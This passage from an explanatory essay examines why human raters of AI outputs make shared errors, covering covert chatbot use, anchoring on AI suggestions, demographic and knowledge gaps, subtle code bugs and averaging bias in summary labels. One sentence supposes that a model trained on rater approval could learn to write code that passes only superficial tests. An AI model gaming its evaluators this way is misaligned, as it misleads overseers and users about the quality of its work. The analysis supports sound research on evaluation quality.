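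They report that, for 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. In an appendix's simulation with panels of five, panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6 percent, so the exact figure is uncertain.

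The study has no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so it doesn't establish that the inconsistent raters were wrong. Someone who gives a low score to a general question about privacy and a high score to a request for help with stalking may be drawing a sensible distinction, but the measure would count this as inconsistency. The results are evidence that inconsistent raters tend to give lower harm scores, but not that carelessness is the cause.

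Random answers could produce such a lean. A rater who picks numbers between 0 and 100 at random will average 50. If careful raters average 65 on the same prompts, the random one will look more lenient without having any opinion about harm.

The errors of careless raters can be correlated even if their scores are not. If a prompt deserves a 90, two raters who choose scores at random will probably both score it too low, and if it deserves a 10, they will probably both score it too high. Suppose the correct scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, and each rater is equally likely to choose any number from 0 to 100. The correlation between their scores is 0, but the correlation between their errors is 0.43. Averaging scores from more such raters would only bring every prompt's average closer to 50.

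### Errors within and between vendors

Working for the same employer doesn't make raters uniform. Among the 15 raters that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish studied, three were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe, although all of them had trained for the same OpenAI project. Their analysis compared individual raters rather than vendors. Epping and colleagues didn't compare vendors either, because all the participants in their field experiment used one platform.

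A developer that uses two vendors could measure the vendor's effect by giving both groups of raters the same guidelines and gold items. It would then compare the correlation between errors for pairs of raters from the same vendor with that for pairs from different vendors. If the two correlations were about equal, the vendor would not be an important common cause, and splitting panels between vendors would achieve little.

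Suppose instead that the correlation is 0.3 within a vendor and 0.1 between vendors. Four raters from one vendor would then average out as much error as 2.1 independent raters, and two from each vendor would average out as much as 2.7. The developer would also need to check that nobody works for both vendors, because the same person could otherwise judge an item twice and count as two raters.

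## Raters who consult the same AI model

A single AI model can influence raters who work for different vendors and follow different guidelines. Suppose a user asks who the mayor of a town is. One answer names the new mayor, who took office last month, and the other names her predecessor. An AI model trained before the change would probably prefer the second answer, and its mistake can reach many raters in three ways:

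- **Secret use:** Several raters paste the question and both answers into a chatbot, ask which answer is better and submit its choice.
- **Suggestions from the developer:** The developer has a model write a critique or suggest a verdict, and everyone who judges the item sees it.
- **AI search:** Raters look up the mayor with a tool that summarizes web pages. The summary relies on an outdated page, so they all read the predecessor's name.

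Developers can record the suggestions they supply, but they usually don't know which raters secretly use a chatbot. Raters who use AI search can open the original page and notice its date, although those with tight deadlines may not. Using different chatbots may not help much, since Kohli's nine AI judges came from seven developers and were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

### How many people secretly use chatbots

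Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors were fired for using AI to do their work. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, an International Business Times summary of the investigation, says the contractors' work included rating ChatGPT's answers. One worker said colleagues use AI "all the time". Mercor, the vendor that two of the sources worked for, said its contracts prohibit this and that it removes anyone it catches.

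Fear of losing work can also lead people to use AI. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a summary of reporting by New Scientist, describes a worker who was terrified of losing her income. She began using a chatbot to check whether her work followed the guidelines, then found it easier to run everything through one. These accounts are good evidence that some people break the rules, but they don't show how many.

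In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, to write summaries. They used keystroke records and a program that classifies text as human- or machine-written to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. Summarizing is an easy task to give to a chatbot, and they were unsure whether the estimate applied to other work.

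Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed people in July and August 2025 about drones and privacy. They suspected participants of using AI if they met any of three conditions:

- They copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere.
- They pasted text at least once for each question that required a written answer.
- They admitted using AI.

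On a five-minute survey, these rules flagged 8 percent of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7 percent of 49 on MTurk. They flagged nobody in another group of 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin had asked not to use AI. However, the two Prolific groups differed by only four flagged participants, and Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm who had used AI.

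Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers online, 44 had noticed AI use.

All of these estimates concern written answers. AI use is harder to detect when raters only choose between two answers. A rater can paste both answers into a chatbot and then click "A" without pasting anything back, so Xu and Malkin's copy-and-paste rules would miss it. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects look for repetitive phrasing, heavy use of dashes and unusually fast work, according to International Business Times. But speed may not be a good clue either, since Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance.

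A developer could include gold items (questions with known answers) that popular chatbots get wrong but careful people get right. For example, an item might ask who is mayor of a city that recently changed mayors. If many raters choose the former mayor when a quick search gives the new one, they may be copying a chatbot.

Even moderate rates of copying could affect many panels. Suppose every rater who consults a chatbot gets the same verdict and submits it unchanged. If 8 percent of raters did this, that verdict would receive at least two votes on about 2 percent of three-person panels. That share would be 25 to 44 percent at the rates estimated in 2023, and 93 percent at the MTurk rate from 2025.

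### Whether AI users give similar answers

Xu and Malkin asked survey participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, including six who chose Alan Turing and five who chose Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants did. When Xu and Malkin asked ChatGPT the same question, it often suggested Leonardo.

Suspected AI users also gave more similar answers to a question about how drone operators should handle personal data. Their answers had an average similarity in meaning of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the other participants, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 14 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use cited close similarity between different workers' answers as a sign of it.

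Some of this similarity may have causes other than AI. About 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from MTurk, so the comparison is largely between two platforms. Around 41 percent of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have worked together or used several accounts, which could make their answers more alike.

It is also unclear whether people who use chatbots for writing use them for multiple-choice questions. Suspected AI users answered a reading-comprehension question correctly 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.9 percent for the others. Xu and Malkin gave the same question to three commercial AI models, and all three answered it correctly. The researchers suggest that some participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. If raters do the same, a developer might receive a careless verdict with a polished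 explanation and trust the verdict too much.

### The case for AI assistance

AI tools can also help raters notice mistakes they would miss alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI combined human and AI work to prepare data for reward models. Fewer than 20 trained raters compared pairs of answers. They could use search engines and chatbots, had to search when checking facts, and asked an AI model to run code. They were responsible for the final verdict and couldn't rely entirely on AI.

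For each pair, AI models also described the task, listed the qualities a good answer should have and wrote a short guideline for judging answers. People who checked 500 of these descriptions agreed with the AI models 87.4 percent of the time about whether the question was objective, and rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

To test whether this help improved the ratings, Liu and colleagues had the same raters judge three similar sets of pairs, with a different amount of help for each set. They trained a reward model on each set of ratings and tested the models on several benchmarks.

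| Information and tools available to raters | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new ratings (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| AI-written descriptions and guidelines as well | 72.1 |
| Full procedure, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The three sets were not identical, and reward models trained on them differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain from the AI-written descriptions alone could be mostly chance. The gain from the full procedure is harder to explain by chance. Several benchmarks also include questions with checkable answers, such as math and programming problems, so the reward models couldn't do well on those just by reproducing an AI model's opinions.

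This is good evidence that assistance can improve ratings overall. But the experiment didn't separate the effects of search and chatbots, compare items where the AI model was right with items where it was wrong, or test whether raters made more of the same mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also relabeled pairs that raters had already checked, and measured how often different methods agreed with the original labels.

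| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models combined with human work | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The original labels probably favor the methods that use AI. The raters who produced them could consult AI models, and an AI model had already marked answers to many objective questions as correct or incorrect. If raters accepted some of its mistakes, a later method that repeated those mistakes would seem more accurate. The example pairs also came from the same set as the original labels, so they could teach a model the raters' errors.

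If the same AI model influences both the reference labels and one of the methods being tested, two equally accurate methods could differ widely in how often they agree with the reference labels. Suppose the reference labels are wrong on 10 of 100 items because of the model's mistakes. People without AI tools who are wrong on 15 percent of items, independently of those mistakes, would agree with the reference labels 78 percent of the time. An assisted method that is also wrong on 15 items, but repeats eight of the ten reference errors, would agree 91 percent of the time.

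We can't tell how much of Skywork's improvement comes from this effect. But AI models alone agreed with the original labels less than unaided people did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the labels had mostly copied AI models' opinions. People and AI models probably corrected some of each other's mistakes, but the gain in accuracy may be smaller than it appears in the table.

### When more accurate raters make a less accurate panel

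People who see a suggested answer before forming their own opinion may stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Like some guidelines, anchoring on the same model's answers can make each rater more accurate but a large panel less accurate.

Suppose raters who work alone are each right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors. A model's suggestions are right 80 percent of the time. Raters who see one accept it without further thought half the time and otherwise judge for themselves as before. Each rater's accuracy is then

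- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85 percent when the suggestion is right;
- 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 percent when it is wrong.

Their overall accuracy rises from 70 to 75 percent, but the correlation between their errors (ρ) rises from 0 to 0.21.

| Panel size | Majority right without suggestions | Majority right with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 82.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 83.0% |

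The AI model's suggestions make a panel of three more accurate but a panel of five less accurate. When a suggestion is wrong, most raters are wrong too, so adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely. With the suggestions, two raters would agree 70.5 percent of the time instead of 58 percent, even though the suggestions make larger panels less accurate.

More accurate suggestions would also help the larger panel. If the suggestions were right 90 percent of the time and raters followed them just as often, a panel of five would be right about 90 percent of the time.

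The suggestions are also less harmful if the raters' errors were already correlated. In the pool described earlier, raters were right 80 percent of the time on easy items and 30 percent on hard ones, and a five-rater majority was right 78.6 percent of the time. If the model is right 80 percent of the time on both kinds of item, the same suggestions raise the majority's accuracy to 80.9 percent. The raters lose less independence because they had less to begin with, and the model helps them with some of the hard items.

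### Judging before seeing the suggestion

A developer can ask raters to submit a verdict before they see the model's suggestion and let them revise it afterward. The first verdicts record what the raters thought without the model's help. If the developer counts only these, the panel of five in the main example would still be right 83.7 percent of the time.

The developer can also use the model's verdict without letting it influence the raters. In this example, the best method is to accept the raters' majority if at least four of them agree and use the model's verdict if they split three to two. The final answer is then right 88.1 percent of the time, compared with 82.6 percent when raters see the suggestions first. The raters and the model are no more accurate than before, but combining their judgments this way avoids counting the model's mistakes several times.

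That result assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. Yang and colleagues warn that human and AI errors don't necessarily complement each other. If a wrong answer is convincing enough to split the raters, it may be more likely to mislead the model too, which would make the model less useful for deciding close votes.

Yang and colleagues also describe when asking for a new label can reveal a mistake that repeated reviews of the existing label cannot. A reviewer who sees "the second answer names the right mayor" may accept it, whereas one who has to find the mayor's name may discover that the mayor recently changed. But a new label doesn't help if the reviewer finds the same outdated page.

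Comparing first and final verdicts on gold items also shows how suggestions affect raters. Suppose a rater gets 14 of 20 items right before seeing wrong suggestions, and only seven right afterward. If the same rater improves from 56 to 68 correct verdicts on 80 items with right suggestions, the suggestions help that rater overall, with a net gain of five correct verdicts. They may still not help the panel, because several raters may have accepted the same wrong suggestions, so the developer would also need to compare majority verdicts before and after the suggestions.

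Asking for two verdicts takes more time, and raters who expect help may put less effort into the first. Some may also have already asked a chatbot, and their first verdicts wouldn't be independent either. The developer could test whether expecting help makes first verdicts worse by comparing them with verdicts from a randomly chosen group of raters who know they won't receive suggestions.

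## Similar backgrounds among raters

Raters who work alone, without AI tools and under different guidelines, may still come from the same country, speak the same dialect or vote the same way. People with similar backgrounds may share opinions or gaps in knowledge. Shared gaps in knowledge lead to errors, but shared opinions do so only if they conflict with the developer's standard.

### Who the raters are

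Hu and Collier (2024) note in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* that most language datasets contain no information about the people who labeled them. They examined ten that do, covering judgments such as how toxic or polite a text is. In seven, all or most of the raters came from the United States or Canada.

Some studies describe their raters in more detail. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) collected ratings of how offensive social media posts were. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected judgments about the safety of chatbot replies, and *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) did the same for AI-generated images. The most recent figures come from a human-ratings study in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026).

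| Study | Raters | Women | Race or ethnicity | Age or politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, first study | 641 | 54% | 85% White, 13% Black | 59% liberal, 29% conservative |
| Sap and colleagues, second study | 173 | 45% | 76% White, 20% Black | 54% liberal, 30% conservative |
| Aroyo and colleagues, US group | 104 | 55% | 24% White, 22% Black, 21% Latino, 20% Asian | 47% Generation Z |
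| Rastogi and colleagues | 637 | About half | About a fifth each White, Black, Latino, South Asian and East Asian | About a third Generation Z |
| *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* | 549 | 50% | 42% White, 19% Asian, 17% Black, 14% Latino | 44% under 35 |

Several of these research teams deliberately recruited a varied group, so the figures don't show what a typical pool looks like. Sap and colleagues used a screening survey to get racial and political variety, and their first group was still 85 percent White. Commercial pools may also differ. For example, a vendor's pool for a medical project would probably include far more doctors.

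A panel is usually less varied than the pool it comes from. If 13 percent of a pool is Black, 66 percent of randomly drawn three-person panels and half of five-person panels will have no Black rater. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) warn in *Who and What?* that many items may reach only raters from majority groups, even when the pool as a whole resembles the population.

### Values and knowledge

Suppose a chatbot writes that a singer "bodied" a song, which in African American English means she performed it brilliantly. A rater who doesn't know this usage may think it describes violence and mark the reply as abusive. If the guideline asks whether the reply threatens or insults anyone, that rating is an error, and other raters who don't know the usage are likely to make it too. If a rater understands the word but finds it too informal, the disagreement is a matter of taste rather than a misreading.

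A mistake about a local law depends even more clearly on raters' knowledge rather than their values. In most of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light unless a sign forbids it, but in New York City they may do so only where a sign allows it. If a chatbot tells a visitor that the general rule applies in the city, raters from the rest of the country may all accept the answer because it matches what they know. Any of them could avoid the error by looking up the rule.

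A political joke can involve both differences of opinion and factual errors. If a chatbot mocks a mayor for raising a tax, her supporters may find the joke unfair and her opponents may find it funny. Neither group has made an error unless the guideline sets a standard for fairness. But if the previous mayor raised the tax, the joke is also factually wrong, and raters who follow the city's politics are more likely to notice.

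Even raters with the same values and knowledge can interpret a criterion such as "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that asking the same rater twice won't reveal this difference, because each person applies their own interpretation consistently. When raters interpret a criterion differently, the developer should fix its wording, since the raters may not disagree about anything else.

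### Beliefs and offensive posts

Sap and colleagues ran two studies of how U.S. raters' beliefs relate to their judgments. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs and identity.

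The table shows how strongly beliefs correlated with each person's average rating of the five prejudiced posts.

| Rater's belief or politics | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Denies racial inequality or resents minorities ("racist beliefs") | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative rather than liberal | −0.37 | −0.44 |
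| Thinks hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that the racist-beliefs scale accounts for about a third of the variation in raters' average racism scores. Race and gender mattered less. Black raters gave the posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The two groups' average racism scores for the posts did not differ significantly. Women scored the posts about a third of a standard deviation higher than men on both questions.

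These differences seem to come mostly from values. Raters on both sides can understand the words of a post like "Where is white history month?", which was in the study. Sap and colleagues also asked raters for their own perceptions and deliberately didn't define "offensive" or "racist", so the study has no standard by which either side is wrong.

The posts in African American English are a better test of missing knowledge. One describes spending the last three dollars on flowers and a gift card, which is hard to see as racist or offensive. Sap and colleagues expected White raters to find these posts more offensive than Black raters did, but the difference was only 0.14 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. People who scored higher on the racist-beliefs scale rated the posts as slightly more racist, with a correlation of 0.09.

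In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative raters gave posts in African American English higher scores for offensiveness and racism. Some of these posts also contained vulgar language, which conservative raters had also found more offensive in the first study. The higher scores could therefore reflect dislike of swearing, negative attitudes toward the dialect or misunderstanding. The studies measured beliefs, not comprehension, so they are good evidence that raters with similar beliefs judge some posts alike, but weak evidence that unfamiliarity with a dialect makes raters err together.

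### Safety ratings of chatbots and images

Aroyo and colleagues had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They removed 19 of these people for low-quality work. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" was enough to count the reply as unsafe. A safety expert also labeled every conversation, and five other experts checked the labels.

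The majority of the raters disagreed with the expert label in 34 percent of conversations. In 30 percent, the expert considered the reply unsafe and the majority considered it safe. The reverse happened in only 4 percent.

Independent mistakes can't explain this. If each of 104 raters independently matched the expert 60 percent of the time, their majority would fail to match the expert in only about 2 percent of conversations. The raters must have tended to disagree with the expert on the same conversations, and mostly in the same direction. Judged by the developer's safety policy, which the experts help write, the raters made the same errors on about a third of the conversations. But if the standard is what ordinary users consider safe, the experts may have been wrong. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design.

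It is also unclear how much of this comes from background. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a statistical analysis of safety ratings, found no clear differences by race alone or gender alone, but the effect of gender depended on race. Among White and South Asian raters, women reported more safety problems than men, while among Asian raters, women reported fewer.

Rastogi and colleagues studied 1,000 AI-generated images, each with the prompt that produced it. They chose many of the images because earlier raters had disagreed about whether they were safe. Between 20 and 30 people from different combinations of age, gender and ethnicity judged each one. A randomly chosen woman had a 55 percent chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The chance was 57 percent for a Black rater compared with a White rater.

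The differences were concentrated in certain images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated five-person panels and looked for images that one group would usually flag as unsafe and everyone else would usually pass. Of 450 images that might show bias, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of other raters passed. A panel with none of these raters might therefore pass the same images every time.

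Some people may not know the stereotypes in these images, or everyone may recognize them but disagree about how harmful they are. Rastogi and colleagues also compared their raters with an earlier group trained in safety policy, who often passed images of possible bias that the new raters considered harmful. The researchers didn't know the trained group's demographics, so they couldn't separate the effect of policy training from that of background.

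The raters also predicted how harmful other people would find each image. The gap between Black and White raters was smaller on this question, at 53 percent compared with 57, and so was the gap between women and men. On average, raters thought others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves. If "others" meant the rest of the pool, the raters shared a factual error: they overestimated the pool's concern. But some may have been thinking of the people an image targets, who could well find it more harmful.

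### Why group averages say little about one rater

A reliable difference between two groups' averages can still be a poor guide to individuals. The 57 percent figure corresponds to averages about a quarter of a standard deviation apart, if both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. But someone who always guessed that the Black rater in a pair gave the higher score would be wrong 43 percent of the time. In a pool divided evenly between the two groups, group membership would explain only 1.5 percent of the variance in scores.

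Assuming that each person judges as their group does on average is a mistake called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps predict individual judgments. They used about 112,000 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people in the United States and compared three models:

- The first learned from each person's own ratings.
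- The second also learned patterns shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation.
- The third was the same as the second, but with people assigned to groups at random.

Real groups did no better than random ones. For women, the models scored 62.23, 62.25 and 62.41 out of 100, and no group showed a statistically significant difference. However, all three models already had each person's own ratings. If those ratings show that someone is strict about insults, knowing their age may add nothing, even if age would have been useful alone. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models on a similar task and again found that gender, age, race and education didn't significantly improve predictions, while a person's own ratings helped much more.

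Hu and Collier measured the share of variance in ratings that raters' backgrounds explain after accounting for differences between texts. It ranged from 0.5 to 10.6 percent across the ten datasets, and the highest figure came from a dataset that also recorded raters' attitudes and behavior. By comparison, the same kinds of information explained 72 percent of the variance in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election. The text and the rater's background together left roughly 25 to 70 percent of the variance in ratings unexplained.

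Raters from one background can differ greatly from others even when background explains little of the variance in labels. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexism labels, demographics and unexplained variation together made up only 8 percent of the variance. Yet the odds of labeling a tweet sexist were about one seventeenth as high for raters from Africa as for the study's reference group. A group's contribution to the variance depends on its size as well as how much it differs. If 5 percent of a pool scores one standard deviation below everyone else, membership in that group explains less than 5 percent of the variance.

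Hu and Collier's method also measures an effect of background that is the same on every text. Such an effect, like any constant error, matters little for ρ. Maurer and colleagues instead looked for effects that depend on the text, using four datasets of offensive or hateful language. In two of them, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect by itself. But in one of those two, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. A panel of older raters might therefore be more likely to miss hostility that contains no such words, although Maurer and colleagues didn't test this.

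Such findings may not apply to other raters. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of another dataset into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. One apparent effect of religion also seemed to result from which texts the raters received. Hindu raters happened to receive many of the texts with slang, misspellings or non-Latin characters, and tended to rate them as not hateful.

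### Knowledge that the whole pool lacks

Studies that compare raters with one another can't detect the effect of a trait that all the raters share. If every rater is American, nationality explains none of the variance in their ratings, even if they all misunderstand the same British law. Their mistake appears as a difference between texts, because it changes the ratings only of texts about that law. In the study of sexism labels, a tweet that nearly every rater misread would count toward the 92 percent of variance between tweets.

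The same problem affects Chew and colleagues' model, which divides errors between items and raters. In one of their examples, a rater without medical expertise repeatedly marks as false the correct claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. The model attributes the error to that rater if other raters know better, but if nobody on the panel does, the claim looks like a difficult item.

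Recruiting raters from many countries makes such gaps easier to find, but the evidence from international pools is mixed. In two of Hu and Collier's datasets, the raters were volunteers from 87 countries, and background explained only 0.5 and 1.7 percent of the variance. However, these volunteers judged acceptability or toxicity, which did not test their knowledge of local facts.

A knowledge gap can cause most of a panel's mistakes while explaining almost none of the variance. Suppose 2 percent of items depend on a local rule, such as New York's rule about red lights. One tenth of the raters in the pool know the rule and always judge these items correctly, and the rest always get them wrong. On the other items, each rater is independently wrong 10 percent of the time.

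| | One rater | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on ordinary items | 10% | 0.9% |
| Wrong on local items | 90% | 99.1% |
| Wrong overall | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| Share of all errors that are on local items | 16% | 70% |

The majority vote removes most ordinary mistakes but almost none of the local ones. Yet whether a rater knows the rule explains less than 0.05 percent of the variance in errors across the whole set, because it affects so few items. Hu and Collier's low figures are therefore good evidence against guessing a person's judgments from their demographics, but they don't rule out serious shared errors on particular subjects.

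These shared errors are most likely where a question has a definite answer, few raters know it, and the rest don't look it up. Developers can measure them by checking raters' verdicts against the law, a medical source or the judgment of fluent speakers of a dialect. Testing whether adding people with the missing knowledge corrects the verdict requires experiments that change a panel's membership and measure its accuracy.

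When the cause is unclear, a developer could explain the relevant fact to a randomly chosen half of the raters. Sap and colleagues similarly suggest recruiting raters who understand African American English or telling raters beforehand that the dialect's features aren't inherently toxic. If raters who learn what "bodied" means stop marking the reply as abusive, most of the others probably misunderstood it. The explanation should give only the meaning, because telling raters that the phrase is harmless could pressure them to change their verdict.

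If raters still disagree once they know the facts, they may differ in values or interpretation. For the joke about the mayor, the developer can correct the claim about who raised the tax, but can't settle whether mocking her is fair by checking a source. The same is true of an image that some people find demeaning and others find harmless. The developer has no basis for calling either group's shared verdict an error until it decides whose judgment should count.

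## Technical errors that most raters miss

A rater who doesn't know New York's rule about red lights can look it up. Technical errors are harder to catch, because a rater may not realize there is anything to look up. Raters who lack the same knowledge, run the same quick tests, and stop when an answer looks complete tend to accept the same faulty work.

### A program that passes the obvious tests

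Suppose a user asks for a Python program that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "safedir". A chatbot writes this:

```
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError
    return open(full)
```

The program works out the file's full address and refuses to open the file unless that address starts with "/safedir".

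| Address | Should it open? | Does it open? |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | Yes | Yes |
| /etc/passwords.txt | No | No |
| /safedir/../etc/passwords.txt | No | No |
| /safedir-private/salaries.txt | No | Yes |

In the third address, ".." means "go up one folder", a common trick for escaping from a folder. The program handles it correctly, so a rater who tries it may think the program is secure. But the last address also begins with "/safedir" even though it belongs to a different folder, so the program opens a file it should have protected. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a longer program with the same bug, written by GPT-4.

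Suppose 20 percent of the raters in a pool know to try a folder with a similar name, and the rest try only the first three addresses. On average, one rater in a panel of five catches the bug. There is a 67 percent chance that at least one rater catches it, but only a 6 percent chance that a majority does. A model trained to win raters' approval could learn to write programs that pass only these simple tests.

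The developer could reject any program that a single rater objects to. But if each rater also wrongly objects to 10 percent of good programs, independently of the others, a panel of five would reject 41 percent of the good programs.

### Bugs that paid reviewers missed

At OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues tested how well people catch subtle bugs. They paid contractors to add bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, then had other contractors review it. The reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Even so, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticize code, each caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did.

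After reading the contractors' reviews, the researchers gave three main reasons for the gap, starting with the most important:

- The contractors made fewer comments than the AI models.
- They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works.
- Some of the bugs were very hard to find.

This ranking is the researchers' impression, not a measurement. If it is right, many contractors stopped looking for errors too early, even though they had time to run tests.

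The planted bugs were probably harder to find than ordinary ones. The contractors who added them had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this. The researchers also used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews of these to human reviews 63 percent of the time, although the AI reviews contained more invented bugs. But raters had already caught every natural bug in the experiment, so this set leaves out the errors that raters tend to miss. Neither set shows how often raters overlook bugs in their normal work.

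A second opinion can add little. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one rater had called "flawless". When a second person checked the answers in which it reported a problem, with its critiques to help, they found a serious problem 24 percent of the time. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a rating low enough to suggest a similarly serious problem only 6 percent of the time. If serious problems were equally common in both sets, the unaided raters missed at least three quarters of them.

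However, the sets probably weren't comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in one of them. Some people may also have believed a false critique. The comparison suggests that two raters often overlook the same problem, but it doesn't measure the correlation between their errors.

Contractors saw two solutions to a programming-contest problem, one of which passed the contest's tests, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running any code. Their accuracy fell as the problems became harder, and AI critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy.

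Newer evidence is also mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and didn't save them time. In a later post about an AI code reviewer, OpenAI says its 2024 methods were designed for simpler tasks and that a reviewer needs to see the whole codebase and run code.

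### Summaries with one false sentence

Raters can also miss an error because the rest of the answer is good. Many datasets label a summary "faithful" only if the source document supports every sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examines whether people apply this rule or accept summaries that are mostly right.

The researchers used four benchmarks (standard test sets) that give one label for each whole summary. Five AI judges marked every sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0), and the researchers combined these marks in two ways. Under the strict rule, a summary's score is its lowest mark, and under the averaging rule, it is the mean. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence therefore gets 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the averaging rule. If raters apply the strict rule and the judges are accurate enough, the benchmark's labels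 should correlate more strongly with the strict scores than with the averaged ones.

The table shows how many judges' average scores matched the labels better, and the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | Judges whose average scores matched better | Correlation with strict scores | Correlation with average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
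| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The small differences on the last two benchmarks don't rule out averaging. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that the gap would be only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN if 60 percent of the labels came from averaging, and zero on DiverSumm if 40 percent did.

The judges' mistakes are a bigger problem for the test, because they affect strict scores more than average scores. If a judge wrongly flags 10 percent of supported sentences, a fully supported eight-sentence summary has a 57 percent chance of getting a strict score of 0, but its average score will be about 0.9. The researchers therefore calculated how often a judge could be wrong before the test became invalid. For AggreFact-CNN, the limit was 17.5 percent of sentences. Using only 82 usable sentences, they estimated that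 all five judges were below it, at 12 to 16 percent. The paper says the margins of error also stay below the limit, but its appendix gives upper bounds of 22 to 26 percent.

The two benchmarks with consistent results have their own weaknesses. HaluEval's "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries from a news dataset, and ChatGPT generated the false ones (*HaluEval*, 2023). Because these labels aren't raters' judgments, they can't show how people judge summaries.

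On AggreFact-Other, averaging could match the labels better than strict scoring even if raters followed the strict rule perfectly. The calculation of the limit assumes that each sentence in a summary is supported or unsupported independently of the others. But when a person checked 25 of these summaries, only about 4 percent mixed supported and unsupported sentences. Suppose every summary has two sentences, half of the summaries are fully supported, the rest are fully unsupported, and a judge misjudges 20 percent of sentences. Averaging the judge's two marks reduces the effect of its mistakes, so the average scores would correlate with perfect labels at 0.73 and the strict scores at 0.63. The 4 percent figure is uncertain because more than half of the sampled sentences were fragments or too unclear to use.

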